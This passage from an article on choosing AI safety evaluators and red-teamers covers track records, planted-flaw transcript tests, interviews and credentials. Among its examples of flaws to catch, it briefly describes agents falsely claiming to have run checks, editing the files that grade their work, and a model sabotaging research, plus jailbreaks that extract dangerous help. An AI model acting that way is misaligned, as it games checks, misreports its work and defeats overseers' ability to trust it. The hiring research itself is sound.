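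Poor results also regress towards the average. Someone 2 standard deviations below average in one campaign can expect to be only 0.8 below in the next, so dismissing people after one bad campaign loses some good ones. People tend to regress towards the average of their own group, so a contest entrant who came top among professionals will tend to fall back towards the professionals' average, which may be well above that of an employer's usual applicants.

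The 0.4 is only an illustration, though it is close to what researchers have found for forecasters from one season to the next.

### Do top forecasters stay on top?

In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began a tournament in which several teams of researchers recruited people to forecast world events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers worked on one team, the Good Judgment Project, which asked its volunteers more than 100 questions in a typical season. At the end of each season, the project named the best 2 per cent of them superforecasters.

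AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that performance in consecutive years correlated at 0.65 across all forecasters. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports lower correlations. Forecasters' leaderboard ranks in the project correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. Among prediction-market traders, who were ranked by earnings, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18. Bounty earnings may be a similarly poor guide to a red-teamer's skill, since they also depend on picking the right target at the right time.

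In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues describe the superforecasters as "defying expectations of regression toward the mean" two years in a row. Taken literally, that would mean luck played no part in their selection. A companion article from AI Impacts says there was some regression.

The organisers also put the superforecasters together in elite teams, whose members shared news and questioned each other more than other forecasters did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Their later success therefore reflects both their own ability and the teams they were in. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.65 from one year to the next, only about 27 per cent of people in the top 2 per cent one year would be there again the next. If the superforecasters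 had to finish in the top 2 per cent again to keep their title, the elite teams may account for much of the gap between that 27 per cent and the 70 per cent who kept it.

Results are more consistent within a season. Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly split each forecaster's questions in half and found a correlation of 0.74 between the halves. Consistency depends heavily on how many questions each person answers. For the two later tournaments they studied, Himmelstein and colleagues compared people's accuracy in the first half of the season with their accuracy in the second. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.40 for volunteers in 2018, who answered an average of 14 questions each, and 0.54 to 0.66 for paid workers in 2019, who answered about 55.

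These two tournaments also compared records with tests. Before anyone had a record, reasoning tests and other background information correlated at a little over 0.2 with later accuracy. Records alone correlated at 0.41 in 2018 and 0.55 in 2019, and adding the background information didn't help. Past performance became more important than background information after only about 20 questions had resolved, though in 2018 it took about 60 before the extra data clearly justified a more complicated statistical model.

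The forecasters had two advantages that red-teamers usually lack. Many of them answered the same questions, and each question eventually had a definite answer. A lab might get 20 comparable results from raters in an afternoon by planting flaws in transcripts, but a red-teamer who finds two serious flaws a year would need ten years to find 20.

### Star analysts who changed employer

A person's good record may also depend on the employer they are leaving. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda tested this on star security analysts, who research companies for investors. Those who changed employers did worse immediately and for at least five years afterward. The data cover investment banks from 1988 to 1996, according to an earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda.

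Performance fell most among analysts who moved to less capable firms and among those who left without their colleagues. Analysts who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years. Those who joined better firms, or who brought teammates along, showed no significant decline.

Regression to the mean could explain part of the decline, because people become stars after unusually good results and would tend to decline wherever they worked. It doesn't easily explain why the decline depended on where they went. But better firms may have hired better analysts, and the lack of a significant decline doesn't prove there was none. Still, the results fit well with those of the forecasting project, where top performers who got better colleagues maintained their accuracy.

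AI labs give their red-teamers resources that an outside auditor might not, such as models without safeguards, internal tools and colleagues who know how the model was trained. Someone who found many flaws with these resources may find fewer at an auditing firm. The firm could try to hire a small team together or negotiate similar access. A bounty hunter who worked alone through a public website would probably lose less by moving. Research on American football described in the MIT Sloan article also suggests that whether stars keep performing after a move depends on the kind of job they do.

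### Objections to hiring on track record

A track record can reflect opportunity as well as skill. Some bug bounty schemes admit hunters by invitation only, which gives those hunters targets that others never see. Reviewers may also favour established names. Zheng and colleagues examined 259 pairs of similar HackerOne reports with different outcomes. The hunter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in about 60 per cent of pairs, and the hunter with the lower reputation did in about 25 per cent. The rest were ties. They also used an AI classifier to find doubtful reports. Human reviewers had accepted 59 per cent of the doubtful reports from hunters with high reputations and 31 per cent of those from other hunters.

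This is suggestive, but reports with similar text can still differ in merit. In Zheng and colleagues' example, two hunters reported the same type of flaw on different organisations' websites, and the reviewer who rejected one explained that nothing sensitive was at stake there. Experienced hunters may also supply better evidence in videos and attachments, which the comparison ignored. Accepted reports also raise a hunter's reputation, so some of the causation could run the other way. An employer can avoid the problem in its own records by hiding names from the people who judge findings and assigning targets at random.

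Confidentiality is harder to deal with. The publicly listed reports that Wachs studied make up only around 20 per cent of the flaws HackerOne handles. Private schemes commonly require hunters to sign non-disclosure agreements, and a company may be especially reluctant to publish an embarrassing flaw. AI labs have the same incentive, and also a good reason not to publish a working method for getting dangerous help from a model. A candidate's public record may therefore omit their most impressive findings. A lab could still confirm the number and severity of a former red-teamer's findings without describing them. But labs would have to grade severity in roughly the same way, and a former employer might not want to help a competitor.

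Hiring on records also shuts out newcomers, who need a record to get the work that would give them one. An employer that relied only on records would keep choosing from the same small group, and a record becomes less predictive as it ages. But public contests and bounties let people without the usual qualifications prove themselves. Wachs notes that a credible record of hacking well-known companies can substitute for a degree, and that this may be especially valuable to people from developing countries. Employers can also pay newcomers to join a short campaign on an older model, or test applicants who have no record.

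Finally, track records can reward volume, as raw counts of flaws do. HackerOne's penalties for bad reports reduce this problem but don't remove it. Someone who files 100 reports, of which 60 lead to fixes and 40 don't apply, gets 220 points, while someone who files 20 reports that all lead to fixes gets 140. AI tools make it easier to file reports in bulk, and Zheng and colleagues describe a surge of machine-written submissions that look convincing but contain fabricated evidence.

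Volume can still be useful evidence. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that forecasters who attempted more questions tended to be less accurate, while those who updated their forecasts more often on the same question tended to be more accurate. In the 2018 tournament, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made was a better predictor of later accuracy than past accuracy was, until about 40 questions had resolved. Persistence on one problem may also be a good sign in a red-teamer. A lab could check whether candidates returned to attacks that had failed, which a count of reports would not show.

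## Choosing people by tests and work samples

An employer can judge applicants who have no track record by giving them a work sample, which is a piece of the job itself. Work samples predict performance moderately well in other occupations. Nobody seems to have published evidence that a test predicts how well people judge AI safety, so a lab that wants such a test will have to build and validate it. Researchers have done this for forecasting, a related skill, and their one-hour test predicts forecasting accuracy much better than most hiring methods predict job performance.

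### Building a test

The lab should start with a job analysis, which lists what its evaluators do, how often they do it and how much harm each kind of mistake causes. It can learn much of this in a few days by watching evaluators work, reading their reports and asking them about flaws they nearly missed. If evaluators spend most of the week reading transcripts of AI agents, a jailbreaking contest would test the wrong skill.

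The lab then chooses tasks that represent the main parts of the job. Anthropic did this when hiring performance engineers, who make its models run faster. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes basing the company's take-home test on a problem that resembled real work, didn't depend on a single insight and had enough depth that even strong candidates wouldn't finish. The problem required no specialist knowledge, because people with good fundamentals can learn the details on the job. A safety lab could likewise avoid requiring specialist knowledge by giving every candidate a short brief on how the model should behave.

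The lab should write the scoring key before anyone takes the test, or markers may reward whatever answers they like. For *AgenticVBench*, a set of video-editing tasks for comparing AI agents, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had experts turn vague criteria such as "good pacing" into yes-or-no questions that a marker could answer from the brief, the source video and the finished work. They split, revised or removed questions that produced low agreement. Agreement on the remaining questions reached 96 to 98 per cent, partly because they had removed the hard ones. Markers will agree more often on "Does the report say who could be harmed?" than on "Is the report perceptive?", but if they use only questions like the first, they could overlook a brilliant report.

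A pilot shows which questions work. *Do you really code?* (2021) is a useful example of piloting questions meant to keep non-programmers out of studies of programmers. The researchers first tried the questions on 52 crowdworkers who said they could program. They then tried the most promising ones on 47 who had claimed no such skill, and asked this group to pose as programmers. A safety lab could pilot its test on its own evaluators, on people with no relevant experience who try to bluff, and on current AI models.

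The lab can decide which questions to keep using two figures defined in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025). Item facility is the proportion of people who get a question right. Item discrimination is the correlation between people's scores on that question and their scores on the whole test. A planted flaw that everyone finds can't separate candidates. If the best scorers miss a flaw as often as the worst, something is probably wrong with the question. But with 20 people in the pilot, a question that has nothing to do with skill will show a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in 20, so the lab should drop only the questions that clearly fail. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each person's ability, generally needs larger samples than most labs could find.

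### A test with planted flaws

Suppose the job analysis shows that reading transcripts is the core of the work. The lab gives each candidate 90 minutes to review 40 short transcripts. Sixteen contain one planted flaw each, and the other 24 are clean, though some look alarming. The brief explains what counts as a flaw, such as an agent claiming to have run a check that it never ran, or editing the file used to grade its work.

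Candidates know that about 40 per cent of the transcripts contain a flaw. For each transcript, they give the probability that it is flawed and mark the passage that worries them. Any probability above 50 per cent counts as a flag.

Marking the passage stops people from getting credit for flagging a bad transcript for the wrong reason. Cao and colleagues did something similar with AI agents. They planted a defect in one stretch of a video, and for faults in sound or picture they based 90 per cent of the score on how well the agent repaired that stretch and 10 per cent on whether it left the rest of the video alone.

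The table shows two invented candidates. Anna answers 90 per cent when she flags a transcript and 10 per cent when she doesn't, while Ben answers 80 and 20 per cent.

| Result | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found, out of 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Clean transcripts flagged, out of 24 | 12 | 2 |
| Hit rate | 88% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 8% |
| Flagged transcripts that contained a flaw | 54% | 86% |
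| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.26 |

Anna finds more flaws than Ben but also flags half the clean transcripts. One simple score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gives Anna 38 points and Ben 67. Someone who flagged transcripts at random would average zero.

Whether Ben is the better hire depends on how much missed flaws and false alarms matter. If ten of every 1,000 real transcripts contain a flaw, Anna would find about 1.25 more of them than Ben and raise about 410 more false alarms, or about 330 for each extra flaw. If a colleague needs five minutes to dismiss each false alarm, finding one extra flaw takes more than 27 hours of the colleague's work. A lab wouldn't spend that long to catch a rude reply, but it might gladly do so to catch a model sabotaging its research. The lab should decide how to weigh missed flaws against false alarms before it sees any scores.

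The probabilities measure calibration, meaning how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Only 54 per cent of the transcripts that Anna rated 90 per cent likely to contain a flaw had one. Her Brier score is worse than the 0.48 she would have got by answering 40 per cent every time. A candidate who always answered 40 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but useless, so the lab also needs to look at hits and false alarms. Forty answers give only a rough estimate of calibration. If a perfectly calibrated candidate gives each of ten transcripts an 80 per cent chance of containing a flaw, seven or fewer will contain one about a third of the time.

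In a final half-hour, everyone writes up the same two flawed transcripts. Each report says what the model did, who could be harmed and how easily, how severe the flaw is, and what further test might change that severity grade. The psychiatrists who rated AI mental-health answers agreed poorly about severity, so the lab shouldn't deduct much for a grade one step away from its own. It can give most of the marks for the reasons behind the grade.

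### Pass marks, blind marking and later checks

If the lab has more good candidates than posts, it can take the best. Otherwise it needs a pass mark. In the Angoff method, a common way to set one, several experienced evaluators estimate the chance that a barely acceptable candidate would find each flaw in the test. If the test has 16 flaws and the estimates average 65 per cent, such a candidate would find about 10.4 of them, so the lab might set the pass mark at 11.

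Some candidates will land on the wrong side of the pass mark by chance. A candidate who finds 75 per cent of such flaws in the long run has about a 19 per cent chance of failing, and one who finds only 55 per cent has about a 20 per cent chance of passing. Including more flaws would reduce these errors. If candidates' long-run hit rates average 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 12 points, the count of flaws found has a reliability of about 0.54 with 16 flaws and 0.75 with 40. Giving a second set of transcripts only to people who score close to the pass mark would also help, and would take less work.

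Software can score the flags and probabilities, but people have to mark the written reports. They should mark them without seeing names, CVs or other scores, since the HackerOne research suggests that reviewers favour established names. Two people should mark each report independently so that the lab can measure how well they agree.

The lab also has to find out whether high scorers do better work. It should hide the scores from the managers who will later rate the new staff, because a manager who knows that someone came top may rate that person generously, which would make the test look valid even if it weren't. The lab can also avoid this bias by comparing the scores with how well staff find flaws planted in their ordinary work, though most labs would have to pool their results with other labs.

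### What an interview adds

The transcript test shows whether a candidate can find a planted flaw. It shows little about how the candidate would decide where to look, or whether they would stand by an unwelcome finding when the product team wants to launch. A lab can ask every candidate about both in a structured interview.

One question might be, "Tell us about a time you found a problem that other people wanted to ignore." The interviewers could score the answers like this:

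- 1 point: the candidate let the matter drop, or has no example.
- 3 points: the candidate reported the problem but did nothing more.
- 5 points: the candidate gathered evidence, put it in writing and followed up until someone with authority made a decision.

Recent graduates could answer from their studies or volunteer work. Another question could describe a hypothetical case where the launch is tomorrow and the candidate has seen one alarming conversation among 5,000 but can't reproduce it. Candidates would answer well if they explained what they would report that night, how sure they would be and what they would test next, and poorly if they would keep quiet until the problem happened again.

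The interviewers can also ask about the candidate's written report. For example, they can say that the dangerous instructions the model gave are easy to find with a search engine, and ask whether the candidate would change the severity grade and why. People who wrote their own report should find this fairly easy. The interviewers should see the report but not its mark, so that they judge the answers independently.

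### Screening at three AI projects

Published accounts of real screening are short. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, describes how the company chose experts to write 1,346 professional tasks for testing AI models, in fields such as finance, law and medicine. Candidates needed at least three years of practical experience. They took an exam in their own field, then did a trial piece of work under the same instructions they would follow on the project, which makes the trial a true work sample. At least one senior annotator reviewed the trial and could reject it or return it for revision. ByteDance doesn't say how many people failed the exam or the trial.

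Cao and colleagues screened about 50 video professionals and accepted 20. They reviewed portfolios, held short video interviews and set a calibration exercise. A training module, also called a calibration exercise, had experts inspect sample videos, write task briefs, mark ambiguous requirements and rewrite broad criteria as checks. These tasks are close to what an evaluator does when designing a test. Common reasons for rejection included too little experience, a weak or unverifiable portfolio and failure to complete the exercise. Most of these reasons concern applicants' backgrounds, so the exercise may have accounted for only a small share of the rejections.

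Unlike those two projects, Anthropic's bounty programme, reported in January 2025, recruited people to judge safety. Claude 3 Opus scored the applications, and all but six of the 405 people invited came through that process. Applicants said whether they were newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bug hunters, and most of those invited had some experience of jailbreaking. Scoring written answers measures how well people write about attacking models, which may differ from how well they attack them.

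None of the three descriptions of recruitment includes a check of screening scores against later performance. Anthropic was well placed to run one, since it had application scores for several hundred people and could see what they later submitted. However, nearly everyone it invited had scored well, so range restriction would have hidden part of any relationship.

Models may be unreliable markers of applications. Castleman and Shen (2026) tested models in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* on sets of CVs in which either one candidate was better qualified or the candidates were equal. Many models couldn't consistently pick the better candidate, and they didn't reliably decline to choose between equals. They also selected demographic groups at different rates, sometimes favouring historically marginalised ones. Scoring essays is a different task, but a lab can test its marker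 in the same way, using pairs of applications where the lab already knows which is better.

Hume gives some informal evidence for Anthropic's engineering test, which more than 1,000 candidates had taken by early 2026. The person with by far the best score in the first group joined the company and soon found a way around a software bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's strongest engineers came straight from their first degree, and their CVs alone might not have got them hired. These stories are encouraging, but they only cover people who passed, and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done. Hume also does not report a correlation between test scores and job performance.

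### A one-hour test of forecasting

The best evidence that a short test can predict judgement comes from forecasting. The Good Judgment Project needed about nine months and 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article by one of its participants. In a paper with the same title, Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024) set out to do this in an hour, using a mix of reasoning tasks and real forecasting questions.

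Their test explained 75 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy in forecasting a wide variety of events, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. People in the top 20 per cent forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. Two-thirds of the superforecasters who took the test scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who accepted only the top quarter would have turned away a third of them, despite their excellent records.

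The reasoning tasks account for much of the tests' ability to predict forecasting accuracy. One tests whether people wrongly think that a 9-in-100 chance is better than a 1-in-10 chance, and another tests how well they revise a probability when they get new information. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) studied these tasks without the forecasting questions, first on 170 people recruited through Facebook and then on 1,194 others. In the larger group, scores correlated at about 0.67 with later forecasting accuracy.

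Merkle and colleagues also used the smaller group to find out how much testing time matters. The last column below uses the formula to show the gain in forecasting accuracy, in standard deviations, from hiring ten of 100 applicants.

| Testing time | Correlation with accuracy | Average gain per hire |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| 38 minutes | 0.67 | 1.18 |
| 103 minutes | 0.70 | 1.23 |

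The shortest version of the test gives 87 per cent of the benefit of the longest in a sixth of the time, but the tasks reveal more about weak forecasters than strong ones. An employer could use a short test to remove the weakest candidates, then use harder tasks to choose among the rest.

These correlations are far higher than the roughly 0.2 that Himmelstein and colleagues found for reasoning tests and background information in earlier tournaments. Facebook recruits probably vary more in ability than volunteers who sign up to forecast politics for months, which may explain part of the difference, because a narrower range of ability lowers the correlation. The newer studies also used more tasks, and in Merkle and colleagues' work people forecast only numbers such as prices, which may require the same numerical skills as the tests. A lab that tested highly educated applicants for safety work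 should expect a much lower correlation than 0.87.

A safety lab could copy the project's practice of scoring people on outcomes rather than supervisors' opinions. It could also copy how the project chose its data splits. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, explains that the researchers decided in advance which rounds of questions would serve as predictors and which as outcomes. This prevented them from choosing whichever split made the test look best. A lab can score a safety test the same day because it knows where it planted the flaws, whereas the forecasting test's real-world questions take a month or more to resolve.

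### When candidates let an AI answer

Take-home tests are the easiest to hand to an AI. Hume estimates that by May 2025, more than half of the candidates for Anthropic's engineering jobs would have scored better by leaving the whole task to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. Hume made the problem harder and cut the limit to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score in that time.

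Anthropic had always let candidates use AI on this test, as they would at work. Some colleagues suggested banning it, but Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted a test on which people could still distinguish themselves. Others suggested requiring candidates to beat the model by a clear margin. Hume feared that people would spend half their time understanding the problem, fall behind the model and end up just watching it. The third version consists of puzzles in an odd, tiny programming language, which the model did poorly on, and Hume regrets that it looks less like the job. Much stronger models have come out since, so people may no longer do better than models even on those puzzles.

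There is less sign of cheating on short, timed tests. Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, looked for a rise in applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and found almost no change. Deeper Signals, a company that sells hiring tests, reports that the data covered more than a million applicants over the 27 months before and after the release. The timed cognitive test and the personality items, which appeared one at a time, made it hard to copy questions into another program. But a small number of cheaters could go unnoticed in an average, and the data stop in early 2025, before models became as capable as they are now.

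Candidates can also use AI to cheat in live interviews. SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills* describes tools that display AI answers on a candidate's screen without the interviewer seeing them, and cites a survey in which 59 per cent of hiring managers suspected candidates of using AI during live assessments. Such suspicions may be exaggerated. HRreview's *Fears of AI cheating in hiring ‘overblown’* reports another survey, in which 62 per cent of personnel staff believed that candidates used AI to cheat, but only 26 per cent had seen evidence of it.

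A safety lab can hold the transcript test on its own premises, or pay a test centre to supervise it. It can also run current models on every transcript and favour flaws the models miss. The lab can already have models read its transcripts, so it needs people mainly to catch what the models overlook, as Bowman did in Anthropic's sabotage exercise. Candidates could then use whatever AI they liked, and the lab would score what they added. But such flaws will become harder to find as models improve. Those that remain may also be oddities, and finding them may be a poor guide to how well a candidate would do the rest of the job.

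### Leaked and outdated questions

If every candidate sees the same few questions, people can memorise and share them, as *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) points out. The usual defence is a large bank of questions. If the lab has 200 transcripts and draws 40 at random for each candidate, any two candidates will share eight on average. The lab can add to the bank by planting similar flaws in new transcripts, much as Cao and colleagues produced tasks in batches by damaging public videos. It should also watch for transcripts on which candidates suddenly do better, since that may mean they have leaked.

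Random sets will differ in difficulty, which is unfair to whoever gets a hard one. The lab can reduce this unfairness by using the facility figures from its pilot to grade the flaws as easy, medium or hard, then drawing the same number of each for every person.

Even secret questions go out of date. Anthropic needed three versions of its engineering test in about two years because its own models kept catching up. The flaws in a safety test can also become outdated, since a 2026 model may no longer make the mistakes of a 2024 one. Every few months, the lab could replace a quarter of its transcripts with ones containing flaws from recent models, and keep the rest to compare new candidates with earlier ones. Setti and colleagues found that the properties of their forecasting questions were reasonably stable after a month, but a month is too short a test for an employer that hires once a year.

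### Group differences in scores

A modest gap between groups' average scores can produce a large gap in who gets hired. The published gaps between White and Black candidates are 0.79 standard deviations on ability tests and 0.23 in structured interviews. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the pass mark is set so that half of White candidates pass, about 21 per cent of Black candidates would pass the ability test and 41 per cent the interview. If only 10 per cent of White candidates pass, the figures for Black candidates fall to about 2 and 7 per cent.

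Nobody knows how large the gap would be on a test with planted flaws. Some of it might come from skills the job doesn't require. Having to read forty transcripts in 90 minutes favours fast readers of English, and an evaluator hired to test a model in Hindi or Arabic may rarely need that skill. If the job analysis shows that speed matters little, the lab should allow more time or use fewer transcripts. It can also offer the test in other languages, but it would have to pilot each version separately.

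Dropping the test wouldn't necessarily make selection fairer, because the lab would then rely more on CVs and reputations. Hume's engineers who had few formal credentials got their chance through a test.

### Long unpaid tests

A two-hour test for 100 applicants takes 200 hours of their time, and if the lab hires ten, the other 90 get nothing for it. People with children or a second job may not apply, and good candidates with other offers may not bother. Hume first allowed four hours because candidates said they wanted time to recover if they got stuck. But finding four free hours delayed applications by weeks, so the second version took two. Many candidates worked past the four-hour limit because they were enjoying themselves, so an interesting test may put fewer people off.

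The forecasting results suggest starting with a much shorter test. A lab could give all 100 candidates a 20-minute test with a handful of transcripts and invite the best 30 to the full version. At $100 an hour, roughly the rate for an evaluator on $200,000 a year, paying those 30 for two hours would cost $6,000, or $600 per hire. Paying all 100 to take the full version would cost $20,000. The short test would screen out some good people, so the lab should set its pass mark low.

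## Choosing people by credentials and experience

Credentials can screen out candidates who lack essential knowledge, but they do little to identify the best remaining candidates. Years of experience are an especially poor guide. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary occupations and medical journals. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether degrees or past jobs predict how well people judge AI safety, although regulators and AI companies already rely on both.

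### The European Union's list of qualifications

The closest thing to a standard for evaluators is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies. Appendix 3.4 requires a company's evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. It gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

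- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having developed a published method for evaluating models that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

Meeting one of these criteria is enough, and a company can argue that another qualification is equivalent. The second criterion is a track record of designing evaluations, but someone who built a famous benchmark may still be poor at spotting dangerous behaviour in transcripts. Publications are also a track record if they report similar work. A PhD or three years in a job shows only that examiners or an employer found the person's work acceptable.

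The list works better for some risks than for others. The chapter names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Many people have a doctorate in virology or chemistry, but few have one in how models evade human oversight, so a company assessing loss of control will have to rely more on the other two items on the list.

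Appendix 3.5 also requires evaluations by independent outsiders, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. Outside evaluators need expertise in the risk and skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have security procedures and agree to protect any confidential information they need. The experience requirement excludes gifted newcomers but could admit someone whose earlier evaluations were bad.

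A company that can't find qualified outsiders may go ahead without them if it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The exception is sensible in such a small field, but a company that doesn't want outsiders could use it to avoid them by interpreting "adequately qualified" very strictly.

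The chapter's chairs also want the EU's AI Office to hire more like Britain's AI Security Institute, which paid far more than government usually does, sped up its recruitment and sent head-hunters to California. Their evidence that this worked is that the institute hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so they are judging the recruits by their former employers.

### How AI evaluations describe their experts

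Researchers who compare AI models with human experts generally choose those experts by credentials. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on biology tasks that also require programming, such as writing code for a laboratory robot. The researchers recruited human experts with a PhD in molecular biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. Everyone also needed at least a year of molecular biology or cloning experience and two years of programming in Python, and the researchers checked their CVs.

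These well-qualified experts averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1 on the three tasks, and every AI agent beat the median expert on all three. The experts made mistakes in both biology and programming. They used close to the five hours allowed per task, 175 hours in total, so they don't seem to have given up early.

The credentials may have had some value despite the low scores, because people without them might have scored zero. But a lab that hired one of these people for this work based on a CV would probably have been disappointed.

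In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models design and interpret experiments in AI research. They say their 24 human experts had directly related research experience and had recently worked at places such as Oxford University, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Two or more experts tried each of the eight tasks, and only the best attempt counted as the human standard, so they didn't treat a famous employer as proof of ability. If three people attempt a task and their results follow a bell curve, the best result will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for such experts, though some of that is luck.

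In the strongest attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. An employer hiring evaluators would want people with this habit, but a CV wouldn't show it.

If the experts in a comparison are weak, a model can beat them and look dangerous without being especially capable. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what AI developers should publish about their chemical and biological tests. For any human comparison group, a developer should at least give the number of people and their qualifications. To meet the standard fully, it must also explain how it recruited them. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to disclose likely sources of bias, such as taking all the experts from one research group.

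STREAM has similar rules for the people who grade models' answers. Developers should report the graders' qualifications, any training they received and how well they agreed with each other, but need not report whether anyone tested their accuracy. A developer could satisfy all these rules with graders who shared a mistaken belief.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, which didn't exist when the developers wrote them. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the other three. That makes the results look considerably more worrying, if the experts were good.

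### Accredited audit firms

Audit firms can also be accredited, which means a recognised body has checked their competence and impartiality. Desai, whose own firm sells accredited AI audits, recommends accreditation "where appropriate" for the assessments promised under the White House accord. Desai also wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties and independent checks on the quality of their work.

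Part of this argument is strong, even though it comes from a seller. An audit can fail because the firm helped design the controls it is checking, or because it agreed to leave the worst risks out of its report. Testing individual auditors' skills would not prevent either problem, but an accrediting body can require firms to guard against both.

Desai's argument rests on the long use of such standards in financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy. It does not compare what different assessors catch, so it leaves open whether accredited firms are better at finding dangerous behaviour. An accredited firm can also send a weak team. A developer choosing an auditor should therefore ask who will do the work and what problems those people have found before.

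Cost is also a concern. Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market. Similar gaps could appear among auditors if only large firms could afford accreditation, and some of the people most experienced in testing frontier models work for small research groups.

### Years of experience

The largest review of work experience found that it hardly predicts performance. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) pooled 81 samples of workers and examined the amount, duration and type of experience they had before joining a new employer.

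| What experience was meant to predict | Samples | People | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 44 | 11,785 | 0.06 |
| Performance in training | 21 | 8,176 | 0.11 |
| Leaving the job | 32 | 11,676 | 0.00 |

A correlation of 0.06 means experience accounts for less than half of 1 per cent of the differences in job performance. Restricting the analysis to experience with relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised the correlation only to 0.07, the same validity Sackett and colleagues give for years of experience.

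There were two exceptions, both based on few studies. Experience with particular tasks predicted performance in training, and experience in general predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a job. The second exception means experience may count for more in short red-teaming jobs than in permanent posts, because someone hired to attack a model for two weeks is always new to the job.

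Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* says the studies it covers come from the past 60 years, so probably none of them involve anyone doing AI safety work. Employers had also already chosen the people studied, so range restriction may have hidden some of experience's value.

Years of experience are a weak measure. An employer who compares only years would rate a red-teamer who has found 50 confirmed flaws in five years the same as one who has found two in the same time.

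### Medical peer reviewers

Reviewing papers for a journal is closer to an evaluator's work than most jobs are, because a reviewer reads a technical report, looks for flaws and judges how much they matter. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* who wrote 2,856 reviews between 2002 and 2005. The journal's editors scored each review from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

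The reviewers reported their academic rank, training, research grants and committee work. Callaham and Tercier tested whether any of this separated acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones, or excellent reviews from satisfactory ones. Academic rank didn't, and neither did training in appraising research or having led a funded project. A degree in statistics or epidemiology may have helped reviewers avoid unacceptable reviews, but the result could easily have been due to chance.

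A few characteristics did make a difference. Being on a journal's editorial board multiplied the odds of an excellent review by 1.79. If 70 per cent of other reviewers' satisfactory reviews were excellent, the figure for board members would be about 81 per cent. Working at a university hospital also helped. Reviewers who served on a research ethics board did worse.

Even together, these facts were nearly useless for choosing reviewers. Given one excellent review and one satisfactory one, a statistical model based on the reviewers' backgrounds would pick the excellent one about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

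The journal had already stopped using people who regularly wrote bad reviews, and only 7 per cent of the reviews in the study were unsatisfactory. Range restriction will therefore have weakened the results. Callaham and Tercier wanted to study new reviewers as well, but the journal recruited too few each year.

Earlier research was mixed. At the *BMJ*, younger reviewers and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but age and training explained only 2 per cent of the variation in quality. A study of 201 American reviewers found a much larger effect. A reviewer had an 87 per cent chance of writing a good review if they were under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and hadn't been told who wrote the paper. Without any of these advantages, the chance was 7 per cent. Only 4 per cent of the reviewers, or about eight people, had all four, and not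 being told who wrote the paper isn't a credential. Knowing the editor may partly reflect a good track record, since editors are likely to know whose past reviews were good.

More practice doesn't seem to help either. Science News' *Peer review* describes Callaham's later analysis of everyone who reviewed more than one paper for the journal between March 1994 and November 2008. Their reviews tended to get worse over time, and the main difference between reviewers was how fast this happened.

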